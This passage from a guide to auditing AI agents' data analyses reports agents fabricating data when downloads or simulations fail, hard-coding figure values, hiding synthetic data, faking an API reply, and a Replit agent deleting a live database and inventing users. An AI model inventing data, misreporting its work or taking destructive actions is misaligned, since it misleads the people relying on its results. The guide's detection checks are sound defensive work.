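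The guarantee needs a lot of data, and halving the permitted error takes about four times as many held-back rows. Even with 10,000 rows, the experiments used looser settings than the proof requires. The proof also assumes that rows are independent and covers only quantities that can be written as an average of values between 0 and 1, such as accuracy. A later variant, *The Generic Holdout* (2018), handles a wider range of hypotheses but returns only yes or no. With 40 shops, the coffee manager should use the held-back data for only one test.

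### Blind analysis

Blind analysis lets the agent work with nearly all the data while hiding the answer. Someone scrambles the labels or the outcome, the agent writes and debugs its code on the scrambled file, and the code runs on the real file only once it is final. Bayesian Spectacles' *Flexible Yet Fair* recommends shuffling the outcome in a regression but not the explanatory variables, so the analyst can still see how those variables are related.

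In the coffee data, the manager could randomly reassign the "price rose" label among the 40 shops. The agent would see the real sales, gaps and outliers, but any difference between the groups would be due to chance. It could then decide how to handle Easter week without knowing which choice makes the price increase look better.

The manager has to remove other clues too. If the file contains both revenue and bags sold, the agent can divide one by the other and see which shops charge $9. An agent with internet access or a command line might also find the original file or a price list.

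Scrambling can also hide something the agent needs to know. The shuffled labels would hide that all five shops with missing records had raised their price, which matters for deciding how to treat them. The manager could tell the agent about these five shops without revealing the effect on sales, since they have no later sales to compare. MacCoun and Perlmutter (2015), who advocate wider use of blinding, say that one of its main difficulties is hiding results while keeping useful features visible.

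The best evidence for blinding comes from human analysts. In *Comparing Analysis Blinding With Preregistration in the Many-Analysts Religion Project* (2023), 120 teams answered the same questions with the same data. Of these, 59 used blinding and 61 preregistered. The blinded teams departed from their plans less often, probably because they could fit their plans to the data in front of them. Blinding took about as long as preregistration.

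The two methods also work together. In *A test of the diffusion model explanation for the worst performance rule*, a psychology study, the analyst found an inconsistency in the preregistered plan while working on blinded data and could correct it without any risk of favouring a result. But the analyst found a small coding error only after seeing the real data. The manager should therefore allow bug fixes after the labels come back, as long as the agent keeps both versions of the code and the report gives both results.

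### Records to require

Plans and held-back data don't help much if nobody can establish what happened during the run. The manager should ask for these records at the start, because some are impossible to recreate later:

- Raw data in a folder that the agent can read but not change, with a hash of each file. A hash is a short code computed from a file's contents, and changing even one digit produces a different code. The analysis script should also record the hash of the file it loads. If the agent fills in the five missing shops and analyses the altered copy, the hashes won't match.
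- The random seeds, which are the starting values for any random steps. With the same seed, data and software, a rerun should normally give the same random draws.
- The versions of all software, including the exact language model, and the full text of the prompt. Vaccaro recommends keeping the model's complete inputs and outputs as well, since a provider can change a model's behaviour without changing its name.
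- Every run, including those that crashed or that the agent abandoned. Each should have its own folder and start time so that a later run can't overwrite an earlier one.
- Result files written by the analysis code, which the agent should not type or edit by hand.

The software that runs the agent should create these records automatically wherever possible, because an agent that can invent results can also invent a log of them.

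Asking an agent to keep records doesn't ensure that it will. Lee and colleagues told their agents exactly which files to provide, but 128 of the 135 papers still came with inadequate files or records. The requirements included a time-stamped plan written before the evaluation, training logs for each random seed and a record of attempted work. Even GPT-6 Astra, the strongest agent on integrity, provided inadequate files or records for 9 of its 15 papers. Many of these gaps may be harmless, but a reviewer who lacks the log for a seed can't confirm that the agent ran that seed.

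The agent's own check for completeness may not help either. In one run, Claude Fable 5 planned to test four methods at two settings but scheduled them at only one. It then built a checker from that incomplete schedule, and the checker reported that 41 of 41 runs were complete even though four planned experiments were missing. The manager can avoid this by listing the expected runs from the original plan before the agent starts.

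### When a fixed plan fits badly

Many requests to a data agent have no hypothesis to preregister. A manager might ask why coffee sales differ between shops, and to give a useful answer the agent has to follow up whatever it finds in the data. For this reason, Hardt considers preregistration too restrictive for most complex analysis.

A fixed plan can also be wrong. If the coffee plan assumes that every shop records returns the same way and the data show otherwise, following it exactly would give a worse estimate. *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform* warns that strict adherence can lock researchers into a faulty analysis. Some of these problems are predictable, and Vaccaro suggests writing conditional rules for them in advance. For example, the coffee plan could state that if more than three shops in either group have no records after 1 March, the agent should report a range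 of estimates instead of one.

For open-ended questions, the manager can drop the plan but keep the records, which take little effort once the software creates them automatically. It is still worth choosing the data cleaning steps in advance. *Improving statistical reporting in psychology* notes that researchers can preregister these even when they have no hypothesis to test. The report should then label its findings as exploratory and not claim that a p-value below 0.05 confirms them.

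If one of those findings would change a decision, it needs a separate test. Suppose the agent notices that sales fell only in shops near a discount supermarket. The manager could write a one-paragraph plan for that claim and test it on May's sales. If the decision can't wait, the manager can still act on the finding, but should treat it as a promising guess.

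## Checking that the data were not invented

Invented data usually enter an analysis when a download, simulation or calculation fails and the agent writes plausible values in its place. In the coffee analysis, the agent might use this code to load competitors' prices:

```python
try:
    prices = pd.read_csv("competitor_prices.csv")
except FileNotFoundError:
    prices = pd.DataFrame({"price": rng.normal(8.50, 0.40, size=4800)})
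```

The first two lines try to read the file. If it doesn't exist because the download failed, the last two lines create 4,800 random prices centred on $8.50, one for each of the 40 shops on each of the 120 days from January to April. Everything afterwards runs normally, and no error message appears.

A fallback branch is code that runs only if the first attempt fails. The finished report looks much the same whether or not the fallback ran, so the reviewer has to check the data and the code.

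### How agents filled the gaps in *PRBench*

*PRBench* (March 2026) gave agents 30 published physics papers whose main results came from simulations or other substantial computation. For each paper, the agent had to write the code from scratch, run it and save the results as data files. Physicists at Peking University had already reproduced every paper, so a grading agent could compare the files with correct ones. The accuracy of the data counted for 60% of the score, the code for 30%, and understanding the method and delivering all the required files for 5% each.

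The best of the six agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.3-Codex, scored 34% overall. It scored 92% for delivering what the task required and 78% for understanding the method, but only 43% for its code and 21% for its data. The other five agents scored between 18% and 29% overall. No agent fully reproduced any paper, which required scoring more than 90% on every measure. These models are several releases old, and newer ones would probably score higher. But Codex's scores for delivery and data show that a set of files can look complete when most of the numbers in it are wrong.

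Some of those wrong numbers were fabricated. In several tasks, when the simulation code failed or ran slowly, the agent filled the output files using a simplified formula, typed-in values or a curve fitted by hand. The instructions explicitly banned hard-coded outputs. *PRBench* doesn't count these cases, so it shows how agents fabricate data but not how often. Many other wrong results came from honest mistakes. In one task, a missing factor in a formula left a whole set of results blank.

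One of the fabricated results came from a simulation of quantum spins, which behave like a row of tiny interacting magnets. If each spin has two possible states, an exact description of n spins takes 2^n numbers. That is about 1,000 numbers for 10 spins, but more than 10^30 for 100. A method called the density matrix renormalization group (DMRG) makes the problem manageable by keeping only the combinations of states that matter most. It has two stages:

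1. The warm-up builds the chain a little at a time and discards the least important combinations at each step.
2. The sweeps then move back and forth along the full chain and recalculate each part using the latest version of the rest. This corrects errors from the warm-up, when much of the chain was still missing.

The agent's code appeared to contain both stages, but its sweeps only repeated the warm-up. The scripts that produced the figures didn't use the simulation. They calculated the points from exponential decay formulas with the decay constants typed into the code, such as 0.5 × e^(−distance/6) (these numbers are illustrative). The curves had a believable shape, because effects in such chains often fade with distance in roughly this way, but the values in several important figures were wrong by orders of magnitude.

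A reviewer who opened the output files and skimmed the code would have seen the right columns, plausible values and functions for each step of DMRG. To detect the fabrication, the reviewer had to notice that the figure scripts never used anything the simulation had calculated.

### What one team found in its own agents

*From FAIR to AWARE* (2026) catalogues 28 incidents from four agent systems that its Earth-science team built and ran. The random numbers stored under the names of climate-model output, mentioned earlier, appeared in two of the four systems.

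In one session, an agent tried several ways to reach an online archive of climate-model data. All of them failed, the last at a page that required payment. The agent then invented the data it couldn't download, and the team discovered this only when a person read the final answer. In another session, the system received an empty table and still wrote a fluent answer without warning the user.

During early development, the team also found invented lookup tables and climate averages that the system had labelled as high-confidence and credited to real datasets. A reviewer who only confirmed that the datasets existed would have missed the fabrication.

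The team responded with several rules:

- Software scans the agent's code before it runs and blocks it if random numbers go into a variable named like climate-model output.
- Tools may not fall back on synthetic data. A tool that can't reach its source must return an explicit failure that names what is missing.
- "Unknown" is an acceptable answer.
- A run fails if the agent retrieves data three or more times but calculates no statistic from them. The team added this rule after one agent downloaded the same temperature data five times and did nothing with them.

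*CMIP-Forge* (Pantiukhin, Shapkin and colleagues, 2026) describes how two of these safeguards work in one of the systems. The code scanner looks for variables with names such as `mpi_sst`, which would normally hold sea surface temperatures from a particular climate model. The software also prevents the agent from continuing with made-up dataset details if a search of the data archive returns an error. The scanner has blocked code in practice, but the catalogue is not a representative sample of runs, so it can't show how often agents invent data or how many cases the rules catch.

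There is experimental evidence that allowing agents to stop makes them more honest about invented data. *SciIntegrity-Bench* ran seven models three times each on three tasks with empty or badly insufficient data. One version of the prompt forbade the agent to stop, ask for clarification or report failure, and the other left those instructions out.

| Result (of 63 runs) | Told not to stop | Instruction removed |
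|---|---|---|
| Finished with synthetic data | 36 (57%) | 35 (56%) |
| Did not disclose it | 13 (21%) | 2 (3%) |

These figures also show that not every model invents data whenever the file is empty, although the benchmark's own summary gives that impression. Removing the pressure made agents much more likely to disclose the synthetic data, but hardly less likely to create them. The manager should therefore avoid instructions such as "do not stop until the report is complete", but still needs to check the data.

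Disclosure may not fix the report either. Agents often mentioned a problem in a limitations section and left the main findings and tables unchanged.

### When agents replace data they already have

An agent may also make up data when the real data are available. In May 2026, the computer scientist Nihar Shah told a research-integrity conference that two systems for automated research, Agent Laboratory and the AI Scientist v2, had made up data. Library Learning Space (2026) reproduces the opening of the report in *Science*. NDTV's *New Study Claims AI Agents May Be "Skilled" Researchers* says the systems were accused of fabricating results when experiments didn't go as expected.

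The underlying paper supports a narrower claim. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave both systems a dataset of symbol sequences to classify and code to load it. They had secretly mislabelled 20% or 30% of the test examples, so a system that didn't use the test answers should have scored no more than about 80% or 70%. A much higher score would suggest that the system had used them.

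The study found no sign of that, but it did find that the systems had replaced data. In one of 20 runs, Agent Laboratory used only part of the dataset and scored 71%, just above the 70% ceiling. In another, it created its own synthetic dataset, according to the log to speed up training or prototyping. Neither paper disclosed the change. The AI Scientist v2 used partial or synthetic data in at least five runs and sometimes didn't disclose it. The study also found that both systems favoured experiments with good test scores, a separate problem of selective reporting.

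Agent Laboratory's run with synthetic data scored 66%, which was below the ceiling and looked ordinary. A reviewer who investigates only surprisingly good results would have accepted it. Testing code on a small synthetic dataset is normal, but the agent has to switch back to the real data before it produces results.

Both systems are now old, and their developers don't recommend using their output without checking it. Samuel Schmidgall, who co-developed Agent Laboratory, called the core findings "worth taking seriously", according to NDTV.

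### First check: compare the data with the source

The quickest check is to count rows. If all 40 coffee shops opened every day from January to April, a complete file with one row per shop per day would have 40 × 120 = 4,800 rows. Five shops sent no records for the 61 days of March and April, so the real file has 4,800 − (5 × 61) = 4,495 rows. If the agent analysed 4,800 rows, 305 of them did not come from that file.

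The reviewer should do the counting or use software that the agent can't change, because the agent's own count may be invented, like the 2,400 rows in *SciIntegrity-Bench*.

The next step is to compare the hash of the file the agent loaded with the hash of the original. This catches a file with the right number of rows but different values. If the hashes differ, the agent may have changed something harmless, such as the date format, so the reviewer should compare the two files row by row before concluding that anything is wrong.

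Data that the agent collected from websites may have no original file. The reviewer can look up a random sample of the values instead. If 10% of the competitors' prices are invented, a sample of 20 has an 88% chance of including at least one invented price (1 − 0.9^20), and a sample of 30 has a 96% chance. Prices change, so the reviewer may need an archived page or a receipt from the date the data were collected.

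This check fails if the source contains invented data. In July 2025, a Replit coding agent deleted a live database with records on more than 1,200 executives while the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin was testing the agent (Fortune, 2025). According to Gizmodo, the agent also invented people and overwrote real entries with fake ones. Cybernews reported 4,000 fictional users in *AI coding tool wipes production database, fabricates 4,000 users* (2025). The reports rely largely on Lemkin's account and differ on whether the invented people appeared before or after the deletion.

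If someone had exported such a database for analysis, the row count and hash of the analysed file would have matched the export. The comparison is useful only against a copy that no agent could change. According to Fortune, Replit's chief executive said the company had since begun to separate development databases from live ones automatically.

Matching files also don't show that the analysis used the data. The agent can load the right file and then replace its values in memory, or ignore it.

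### Second check: search the code

The reviewer can search all the code from the run for a few patterns. Each of them also has ordinary uses:

| Pattern in the code | Warning sign | Ordinary use |
|---|---|---|
| Random draws, such as `np.random` or `rng.normal` | The draws become sales, prices or other observations | Resampling real rows, or a simulation that the report describes |
| Fallback branches, such as `except` or "if the file is missing" | The branch creates replacement values | The branch tries again or stops with an error |
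| Long lists of typed-in numbers | They fill a column of data or results | They hold settings, such as the dates of public holidays |
| Smooth formulas, such as `np.exp` | They produce the points in a results file | They draw a fitted curve through real points |
| Words such as "mock", "dummy" or "synthetic" | The final tables use the same file | The agent tested its code before the real run |

When an analysis uses random numbers, it is most useful to check what they stand for. Suppose the agent uses a bootstrap to estimate the uncertainty of the coffee result. It draws 40 shops at random from the real 40, allowing repeats, recalculates the effect, and does this 1,000 times. The random numbers only determine which shops are included, and every sales figure is still a real record. The competitor-price code instead uses random numbers in place of real records.

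Genuine simulations, such as many physics calculations and forecasts that draw thousands of possible futures, may generate their data from random numbers. A rule that banned all random generators would reject these analyses along with fabricated ones. For a simulation, the reviewer should check that the report calls the results simulated, that it states the assumptions, and that the tables contain the simulation's actual output.

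A fallback branch in the code doesn't prove that the agent used it. The log may show which branch ran. If it doesn't, the reviewer can add a print statement to each branch and rerun the code.

The search can miss invented data. A scanner that looks for climate-model names will miss the same random numbers in a variable called `data`. The agent may also have deleted the script, or typed the values straight into a file with its file editor. In *SciIntegrity-Bench*, the script that generated the 2,400 invented sensor readings had the name and structure of an ordinary data-preparation script. The reviewer therefore needs to read such scripts as well as search them for suspicious words.

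### Third check: trace each table to a file

The reviewer starts with a table in the report and works backwards. For the coffee estimate, the steps are:

1. Find the line of code that wrote the table.
2. Find the calculation that produced the estimate of −3 bags.
3. Find the data that went into that calculation.
4. Follow those data back to the line that read them from a file.
5. Check that the file is in the read-only folder of original data.

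If the data in a table trace back to a formula or a typed-in list, they didn't come from a measurement. Tracing the data would have exposed the spin-chain figures in *PRBench*, which came from a decay formula and not from the simulation.

The trail may also end at a file that the agent wrote earlier in the run, and the reviewer then has to find out how the agent made it. A file that looks like a download doesn't prove that a download took place. In another *SciIntegrity-Bench* task, a model had to call an online service but had no access key. It wrote a fake reply, complete with a message ID and usage figures, and analysed that instead. The software that runs the agent should record network requests itself, so that the reviewer can compare them with the saved files.

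Tracing a result to a real file doesn't show that the file contains the right data. In one incident from *From FAIR to AWARE*, a tool stored downloaded data under rounded map coordinates, so two nearby regions could share one file, and a request for the second region returned data for the first. In another, an agent replaced three high-resolution climate models with lower-resolution versions and presented the result as the original selection of ten. Tracing would have led to real files in both cases, so the reviewer should also compare the file's source, dates and coverage with the description in the report.

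### Fourth check: remove the input

As a last check, the reviewer can remove the data and see what the agent's finished code, or the agent itself, does without it.

Testing the code takes less work and applies directly to the report in question. The reviewer copies the code to a clean folder without the sales file and runs it. The code should stop with an error. If it still produces a table, the values come from a fallback branch, typed-in numbers or a saved copy of the data. A saved copy may be harmless, so the reviewer should delete all saved copies and run the code again.

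Code that opens the sales file but ignores its contents would also stop with an error and so pass this test. To catch it, the reviewer can change the data instead of removing them. In a copy of the sales file, they could add 10 bags to every record after 1 March in the shops where the price rose. The average of those records would go from 46 to 56, so the estimated effect should change from −3 to (56 − 50) − (47 − 48) = +7. If it stays at −3, the result doesn't depend on the sales data in the way the report claims.

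A reviewer can test the agent by giving it the original request again with the file missing or empty. The agent passes if it reports the problem and doesn't present results that depend on the missing data. A full set of results with a note about synthetic data in the limitations section should count as a failure.

In 2025, OpenAI ran a similar test on its own models by removing all the images from a benchmark of questions about scientific charts and asking the questions anyway. It classified 87% of responses from its o3 model as deceptive, compared with 9% for the newer GPT-5 Thinking. When it disabled web-browsing tools or made them return errors, the rates were 61% for o3 and 11% for GPT-5 Thinking. OpenAI had trained GPT-5 Thinking on impossible tasks, including ones with missing inputs, and rewarded it for admitting that it couldn't complete them. The improvement may therefore be smaller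 on failures that don't resemble its training.

Those figures are now mainly historical. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) describes a broader test based on real conversations with users. OpenAI had the new model rewrite the last reply in each conversation and used software to label deceptive behaviour. The company uses the test mainly to spot large increases in that behaviour before release. The test doesn't show how a current agent would respond to a missing sales file, so a manager has to test that separately.

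The agent's explanation of its work cannot replace the test. The Decoder describes an experiment in which GPT-5.1 answered questions about images it had never received. The model scored higher when nobody mentioned the missing image than when it was told to guess. Its written reasoning also couldn't show whether an answer was based on a real image.

A repeat run can show how an agent tends to behave, but it can't prove what happened in the original run. Repeating the same test may not add much, because in *SciIntegrity-Bench* nearly every model made the same choice about synthetic data each time it faced the same task. Tests are more informative if each removes a different input, such as the sales file in one and the competitors' prices in another.

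A completely missing file is also easier for an agent to notice than the partial data in Kaynar and colleagues' tests, so an agent that passes a missing-file test may still overlook missing rows.

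## Checking how missing and incomplete data were handled

An agent can analyse a real file and still reach a wrong answer because part of the data is missing. The reviewer has to find out how the agent handled the missing values, including any values it put in their place, and whether another reasonable treatment would change the conclusion.

### Where data go missing

Some values are missing from the source, like the records of the five coffee shops that sent nothing after 1 March. Missing values can be hard to spot because many systems store them as numbers such as −1 or 9999, which an agent may average in with real sales. One test in *SleuthBench* (2026), a benchmark of hidden problems in tables, moves rows into a category that looks ordinary but is an undocumented code for missing values.

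Other rows disappear during cleaning. Many statistics packages drop incomplete rows by default, as Stef van Buuren's textbook on missing data explains in *1.3 Ad-hoc solutions*. In an example from *1.1 The problem of missing data*, a standard regression on 153 rows of air-quality data uses only 116 of them. In Python, a common setting for converting text to numbers turns an entry such as "52 bags" into a missing value. The pandas library returns 0 as the sum of a column that contains only missing values, so a shop with blank records can appear to have sold nothing.

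Agents also lose rows when they join two tables. An inner join keeps only the rows that match in both, so a shop with the code "7" in one table and "07" in the other is dropped without an error message. In *Fail Loudly*, Yan, Deng and colleagues (2026) audited 580 runs in which an agent had scored zero on a data analysis task. In 405 of them (70%), the agent had delivered a normal-looking but wrong result without reporting a failure. One of their examples is an inner join that lost a whole year of data.

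Joins can add rows as well. *Autonomous Data Processing using Meta-Agents* (2026) describes files with no header row, where the code read the first row of data as column names. The join that followed multiplied the number of rows by 260, again without raising an error.

Finally, a tool may return only part of a table that is complete in the database.

### What common treatments do to the numbers

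Suppose a table should contain 100 values, but 30 are missing. The other 70 have a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. The standard error of the mean is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of values.

| Treatment | Values used | Mean | Standard deviation | Standard error | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drop the missing rows | 70 | 50 | 10 | 1.20 | 47.6 to 52.4 |
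| Fill with zero | 100 | 35 | 24.5 | 2.45 | 30.1 to 39.9 |
| Fill with the mean | 100 | 50 | 8.35 | 0.84 | 48.3 to 51.7 |
| Multiple imputation | 100 | about 50 | about 10 | about 1.20 | about 47.6 to 52.4 |

Filling the missing values with zero lowers the mean from 50 to (70 × 50 + 30 × 0) / 100 = 35. A reviewer who knows roughly what mean to expect may notice this.

Filling missing values with the mean is harder to spot, because the mean stays at 50. The squared distances of the 70 real values from the mean add up to 69 × 10² = 6,900, and the 30 filled values add nothing because they equal the mean. The standard deviation falls to √(6,900 / 99) = 8.35, and the standard error to 8.35 / √100 = 0.84, because the formulas count the 30 filled values as measurements.

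As a result, the analysis looks more certain than it is. If the values were missing purely by chance, the 95% interval would contain the true mean only about 83% of the time. In a test of whether the true mean differs from 48, the p-value would drop from about 0.10 to about 0.02. Imputation that the report doesn't disclose could therefore turn an inconclusive result into a statistically significant one.

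An agent can also fill each gap with a value predicted from other columns. This uses more information than filling in the overall mean, but Austin, White and colleagues warn in *Missing Data in Clinical Research* (2021) that it exaggerates the relationships between variables. The method also treats each predicted value as if it were known.

### How multiple imputation restores the uncertainty

Multiple imputation fills each gap several times with different plausible values, and uses the disagreement between the results to measure the extra uncertainty. In the example, it works as follows:

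1. Choose a mean and standard deviation at random from the range that fits the 70 observed values. This step allows for the fact that 70 values don't determine either one exactly.
2. Draw 30 random values from a distribution with that mean and standard deviation, and put them in the gaps.
3. Run the planned analysis on the completed table, and record the estimate and its standard error.
4. Repeat these steps M times.
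5. Combine the M results using Rubin's rules.

Under Rubin's rules, the final estimate is the average of the M estimates. Its uncertainty has two parts. W is the average of the squared standard errors, and B is the variance of the estimates across the completed tables:

total variance = W + (1 + 1/M) × B

The final standard error is the square root of this total. Suppose five completed tables have means of 49.2, 49.6, 50.1, 50.3 and 50.8, each with a standard error of about 1.00. The final estimate is 50.0, W is 1.00 and B is 0.385. The total variance is 1.00 + 1.2 × 0.385 = 1.46, which gives a standard error of 1.21. An agent that filled the gaps at random only once could not calculate B and would report a standard error of 1.00, which is too small.

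With many completed tables, the standard error settles at about 1.20, the same as for dropping the missing rows. Multiple imputation has no advantage here because the table has no other information about the missing values. It is more useful when other columns, such as each shop's earlier sales, help predict them.

Austin and colleagues make two recommendations that a reviewer can check in the code. The model that fills the gaps should include every variable in the final analysis, including the outcome, because leaving out the outcome usually pulls estimated relationships towards zero. The number of completed tables, M, should be at least the percentage of rows with missing values, which is 30 in this example. It is now common to use 20 to 100 tables.

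### When each treatment is defensible

The right treatment depends on why the values are missing. Statisticians distinguish three situations, which the five coffee shops can illustrate:

- **Missing completely at random:** a courier lost the records of five shops by accident.
- **Missing at random:** small shops failed to send records more often, but among shops of the same size the failures had nothing to do with sales.
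- **Missing not at random:** the shops stopped reporting because their coffee sales had collapsed.

The observed data can't show whether values are missing at random or not at random, so someone who knows the shops has to judge.

| Treatment | Defensible when | Warning sign |
|---|---|---|
| Drop incomplete rows | The gaps are unrelated to the outcome, after allowing for the variables in the model | One group loses many more rows |
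| Fill with zero | No record really means that nothing happened | The shop's other products have no records either |
| Fill with the mean or one prediction | The gaps are in baseline variables of a randomised trial | The agent filled in the outcome |
| Multiple imputation | Other columns help predict the missing values | The missing values themselves probably caused the gaps |

*When and how should multiple imputation be used for handling missing data* gives a rule of thumb that analysts may ignore gaps below about 5%, as long as the gaps aren't concentrated among particular kinds of participant in one group. The coffee file lacks 305 of its 4,800 expected records. That is 6.4%, only slightly above the threshold, but all the missing records come from the shops where the price rose, and that group is missing 25% of its records for March and April. The reviewer should therefore check the gaps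 in each group separately.

The order of the cleaning steps can matter too. In a task from *DSGym*, an agent had to drop passengers with no cabin number and then fill missing ages with the median. It calculated the median before dropping anyone and got 28 instead of 36.

An agent may also fill gaps with facts its language model memorized in training. *Cleaning or Recalling?* (2026) tested whether models repair tables using the data in the table or these memorized facts. DeepSeek-V4-Pro got 91% of years right for real films, but only 13% to 18% after the experimenters replaced the names with invented ones. A company's private sales data are closer to the invented names, because the model probably didn't see them in training.

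A language model may not be the best tool for filling in missing data, even on public topics. In *Imputation of Public Opinion Data with Large Language Models* (2026), language models did no better than well-tuned statistical methods. The methods that predicted individual answers most accurately also did not always give the most reliable estimates and confidence intervals.

### When a tool returns only part of the data

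Kaynar and colleagues, whose tests produced the revenue total of 32,000 instead of 48,750, measured how agents respond to faulty tools. They gave four agents 30 tasks involving files, databases and web requests, and set up one of nine kinds of fault in each of 2,100 runs. By their broad definition, 17.3% of all runs ended in a fabricated answer, as did 38.3% of the 324 runs set up to return partial data. The 38.3% is probably an underestimate, because in about 100 of those runs the fault never occurred or left the data unchanged.

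In a separate experiment, Kaynar and colleagues varied only the tool's reply. Misleading partial data led to fabrication in 35.2% of runs, compared with 16.0% when the tool explicitly refused. Agents usually accepted damaged data the first time they received them, which the researchers call "silent ingestion". An instruction never to fabricate reduced the overall rate to 13.7% but didn't help with partial data, because agents can't disclose a gap they haven't noticed.

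They also built a monitor that combines a second, stronger language model with ordinary code. The model reviews the run after an error appears. At the end, the code checks whether the main reported values appear in the tools' output and recalculates totals and averages from the rows the agent received. If a check fails, the agent gets one chance to revise its answer.

| Result | Without monitor | With monitor |
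|---|---|---|
| Correct answers, all faults | 45.6% | 56.3% |
| Fabricated answers, all faults | 17.3% | 10.8% |
| Fabricated answers, partial data | 38.3% | 32.1% |

The monitor made an average of 6.4 extra model calls per run, while the agents took about 11 steps. It helped least with partial data. In 224 of the 324 partial-data runs it never intervened, because no error had appeared. The recalculation didn't help either, because a total computed from half the rows matches those rows. Detecting the missing rows requires a count from outside the run.

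The agents in that study were weaker than today's best models, but newer models can make the same mistake. *Who Verifies the Tools?* (Jeffries, 2026) studied an archive's search tool that returned at most 20 documents. For 1920, its output began "Found 20 document(s)", although 4,772 matched. Three models, including GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Sonnet 5, overstated how complete such results were in 62% of answers. The rate fell to zero when the output included the true total and a warning that the list was incomplete.

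AI reviewers had the same problem. When they could see only the original output, which lacked the total they needed to catch the errors, they accepted all the false claims about completeness that Jeffries had written for the test. They rejected all of those claims when given the corrected output.

The software that connects a tool to the model can also cut data. Sehgal, Panahandeh and Ezzati-Jivan (2026), in *Context Is a Pipeline, Not a Window*, examined an agent that diagnoses computer faults. Its software had cut 3,827 of 11,189 tool results at a fixed length before the model received them. In the affected results, a list near the end reached the model in 4.7% of calls, and one near the start in 99.3%. Two of seven agent frameworks they checked also cut output by position. In a controlled test, the cuts made the agent do more work but didn't reduce its accuracy, because it could find the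 answer another way. Their effect on accuracy when the agent has no other way to find the answer is still uncertain.

Clear notices help agents recover when software cuts off the output they requested. In *TurnCost* (2026), coding agents narrowed their next request 76.9% of the time after a notice that explained what to do, compared with 44.0% after one that only reported the cut.

A suspiciously round row count can be a sign that the results were cut off. *Silent Failures in Agent-Tool Interaction* (2026) found undocumented limits, such as 100 or 1,000 results, on a scientific repository with more than 61,000 entries. An empty result also needs checking, because the agent may have searched for "United States" in a column that contains "USA". *SilentProbe* (2026) examined 94 runs that ended with an empty reply from an online service. In 41% of them the agent wrongly told the user that nothing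 matched, and in 12% it gave a made-up figure.

### How agents perform on imperfect tables

Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *RADAR*, took 53 questions about clean tables and added one kind of defect at a time. OpenAI's o4-mini, which could run code, answered every question correctly on the clean tables. Its accuracy then depended on the defect:

| Defect | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| None | 100% |
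| Outliers, such as a resting heart rate of 220 | 83.3% |
| Mixed units or formats, such as "22 lbs" and "weight = 22" | 79.2% |
| Bad values, such as 9999 | 54.7% |
| Missing values | 50.9% |
| Contradictions, such as an end time before the start time | 41.1% |

The prompt told the models to look for all five defects, but some agents applied generic routines, such as dropping every incomplete row, without identifying what was wrong. o4-mini scored 67.6% when dropping rows was the right response and 44.8% when it had to work out a missing value from other cells, such as body mass index from height and weight.

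o4-mini is now old, but more recent models also struggle. Shi, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *TrustDABench*, removed data that a question needed or made the data contradict each other, so the right response was to decline or ask for clarification. GPT-5.5 did best of eight models with a score of only 24.2%, even though partial refusals earned half marks. Across all models, the score was 16.5% for removed data and 0.5% for contradictions. About three quarters of the failures they inspected gave no hint of a problem.

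They also changed tables without changing the correct answer, for instance by converting units. After these changes, models failed 9% to 37% of the questions they had originally answered correctly. Every model struggled most with extra rows that the table explicitly marked as not being observations. These tests show that prompting agents to watch for defects is not enough. All of them plant defects on purpose, so they don't measure how often agents mishandle ordinary files.

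### The row-count ledger

A row-count ledger records how much data remains after each step, from the raw file to the final model. The software that runs the agent should produce it, or the reviewer can add the counts to the code and rerun it. This is the ledger for the coffee analysis, assuming that the five incomplete shops also averaged 50 bags a day before March:

| Step | Rows | Shops where the price rose | Other shops | Total bags | Reason for the change |
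|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected | 4,800 | 20 | 20 | Unknown | 40 shops × 120 days |
| Raw file | 4,495 | 20 | 20 | 215,070 | Five shops sent no records for 61 days |
| After joining shop details | 4,495 | 20 | 20 | 215,070 | Every shop matched once |
| After leaving out incomplete shops | 4,200 | 15 | 20 | 200,320 | Five shops × 59 earlier days |
| Final model | 35 | 15 | 20 | Not applicable | One row per shop |

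The first row has to come from a source outside the run, such as a calendar and a list of shops, or a count taken directly from the database. That row would have exposed the half-table in Kaynar and colleagues' test.

The total helps to identify unreported imputation. If the agent filled the 305 gaps with zeros, the table would grow to 4,800 rows while the total stayed at 215,070 bags. If it used the old average of 50, the total would rise by 15,250. If the raw file has blank cells instead of missing rows, filling them won't change the row count, so the ledger should also list the number of missing values in each column. If that number falls but no rows disappear, the agent has filled in values.

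Counting shops as well as rows catches errors that cancel out in the row count. Suppose a join loses one shop because of a mismatched code and duplicates another. The table would still have 4,495 rows if both shops had complete records, but it would contain only 39 shops.

Some evidence suggests that records like these help. Yan and colleagues built software that logs row counts and missing values, checks joins and sends problems back to the agent. Across 1,054 tasks, it produced 289 silent errors, compared with 405 for an existing agent. It did much less to stop agents choosing the wrong data, and a log can be complete and orderly even when the data is for the wrong product.

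### Rerunning with a second treatment

Once the reviewer knows which data are missing, they should rerun the analysis with a different treatment. For the coffee data, everything depends on what the five shops sold after 1 March:

| Assumption about the five shops | Their average daily sales | Estimated effect on bags per shop per day |
|---|---|---|
| They sold nothing | 0 | −14.5 |
| Sales fell sharply | 40 | −4.5 |
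| They matched the other 15 shops | 46 | −3 |
| Sales did not change | 50 | −2 |
| The effect disappears | 58 | 0 |

Leaving the shops out also gives −3. The last row shows the tipping point, the value at which the conclusion changes. The five shops would have needed to sell 58 bags a day, 16% more than before, for the estimated effect to be zero. That seems unlikely when the other shops sold less, so the missing records probably aren't the reason for the estimated fall. The estimate has the same wide confidence interval as before, and its size depends heavily on what happened in the five shops.

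*Framework for the treatment and reporting of missing data in observational studies* (Lee, Tilling and colleagues, 2021) includes a real example that tests whether teenagers who smoked at 14 had lower exam scores at 16. Only 3,153 of 14,684 teenagers had complete records, and among them smokers scored 7.9 percentage points lower. Multiple imputation gave a gap of 10.8 points. When the researchers assumed that nearly everyone with missing smoking data was a smoker, the gap fell to 4.3. Every analysis linked smoking with lower scores, but the gap varied more than twofold.

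The manager should choose the second treatment before seeing its result, since picking whichever treatment looks best is a form of p-hacking. The report should state how many values were missing in each group, the likely reason, the method used and both results. Human researchers often omit these details too. *How are missing data in covariates handled in observational time-to-event studies* reviewed 148 cancer studies, and 128 did not state their assumptions about missing data.

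If the two treatments lead to different decisions, the report should give the range instead of a single estimate. It may be quicker to ask the five shops for their sales records.

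## Counting the analyses behind a reported result

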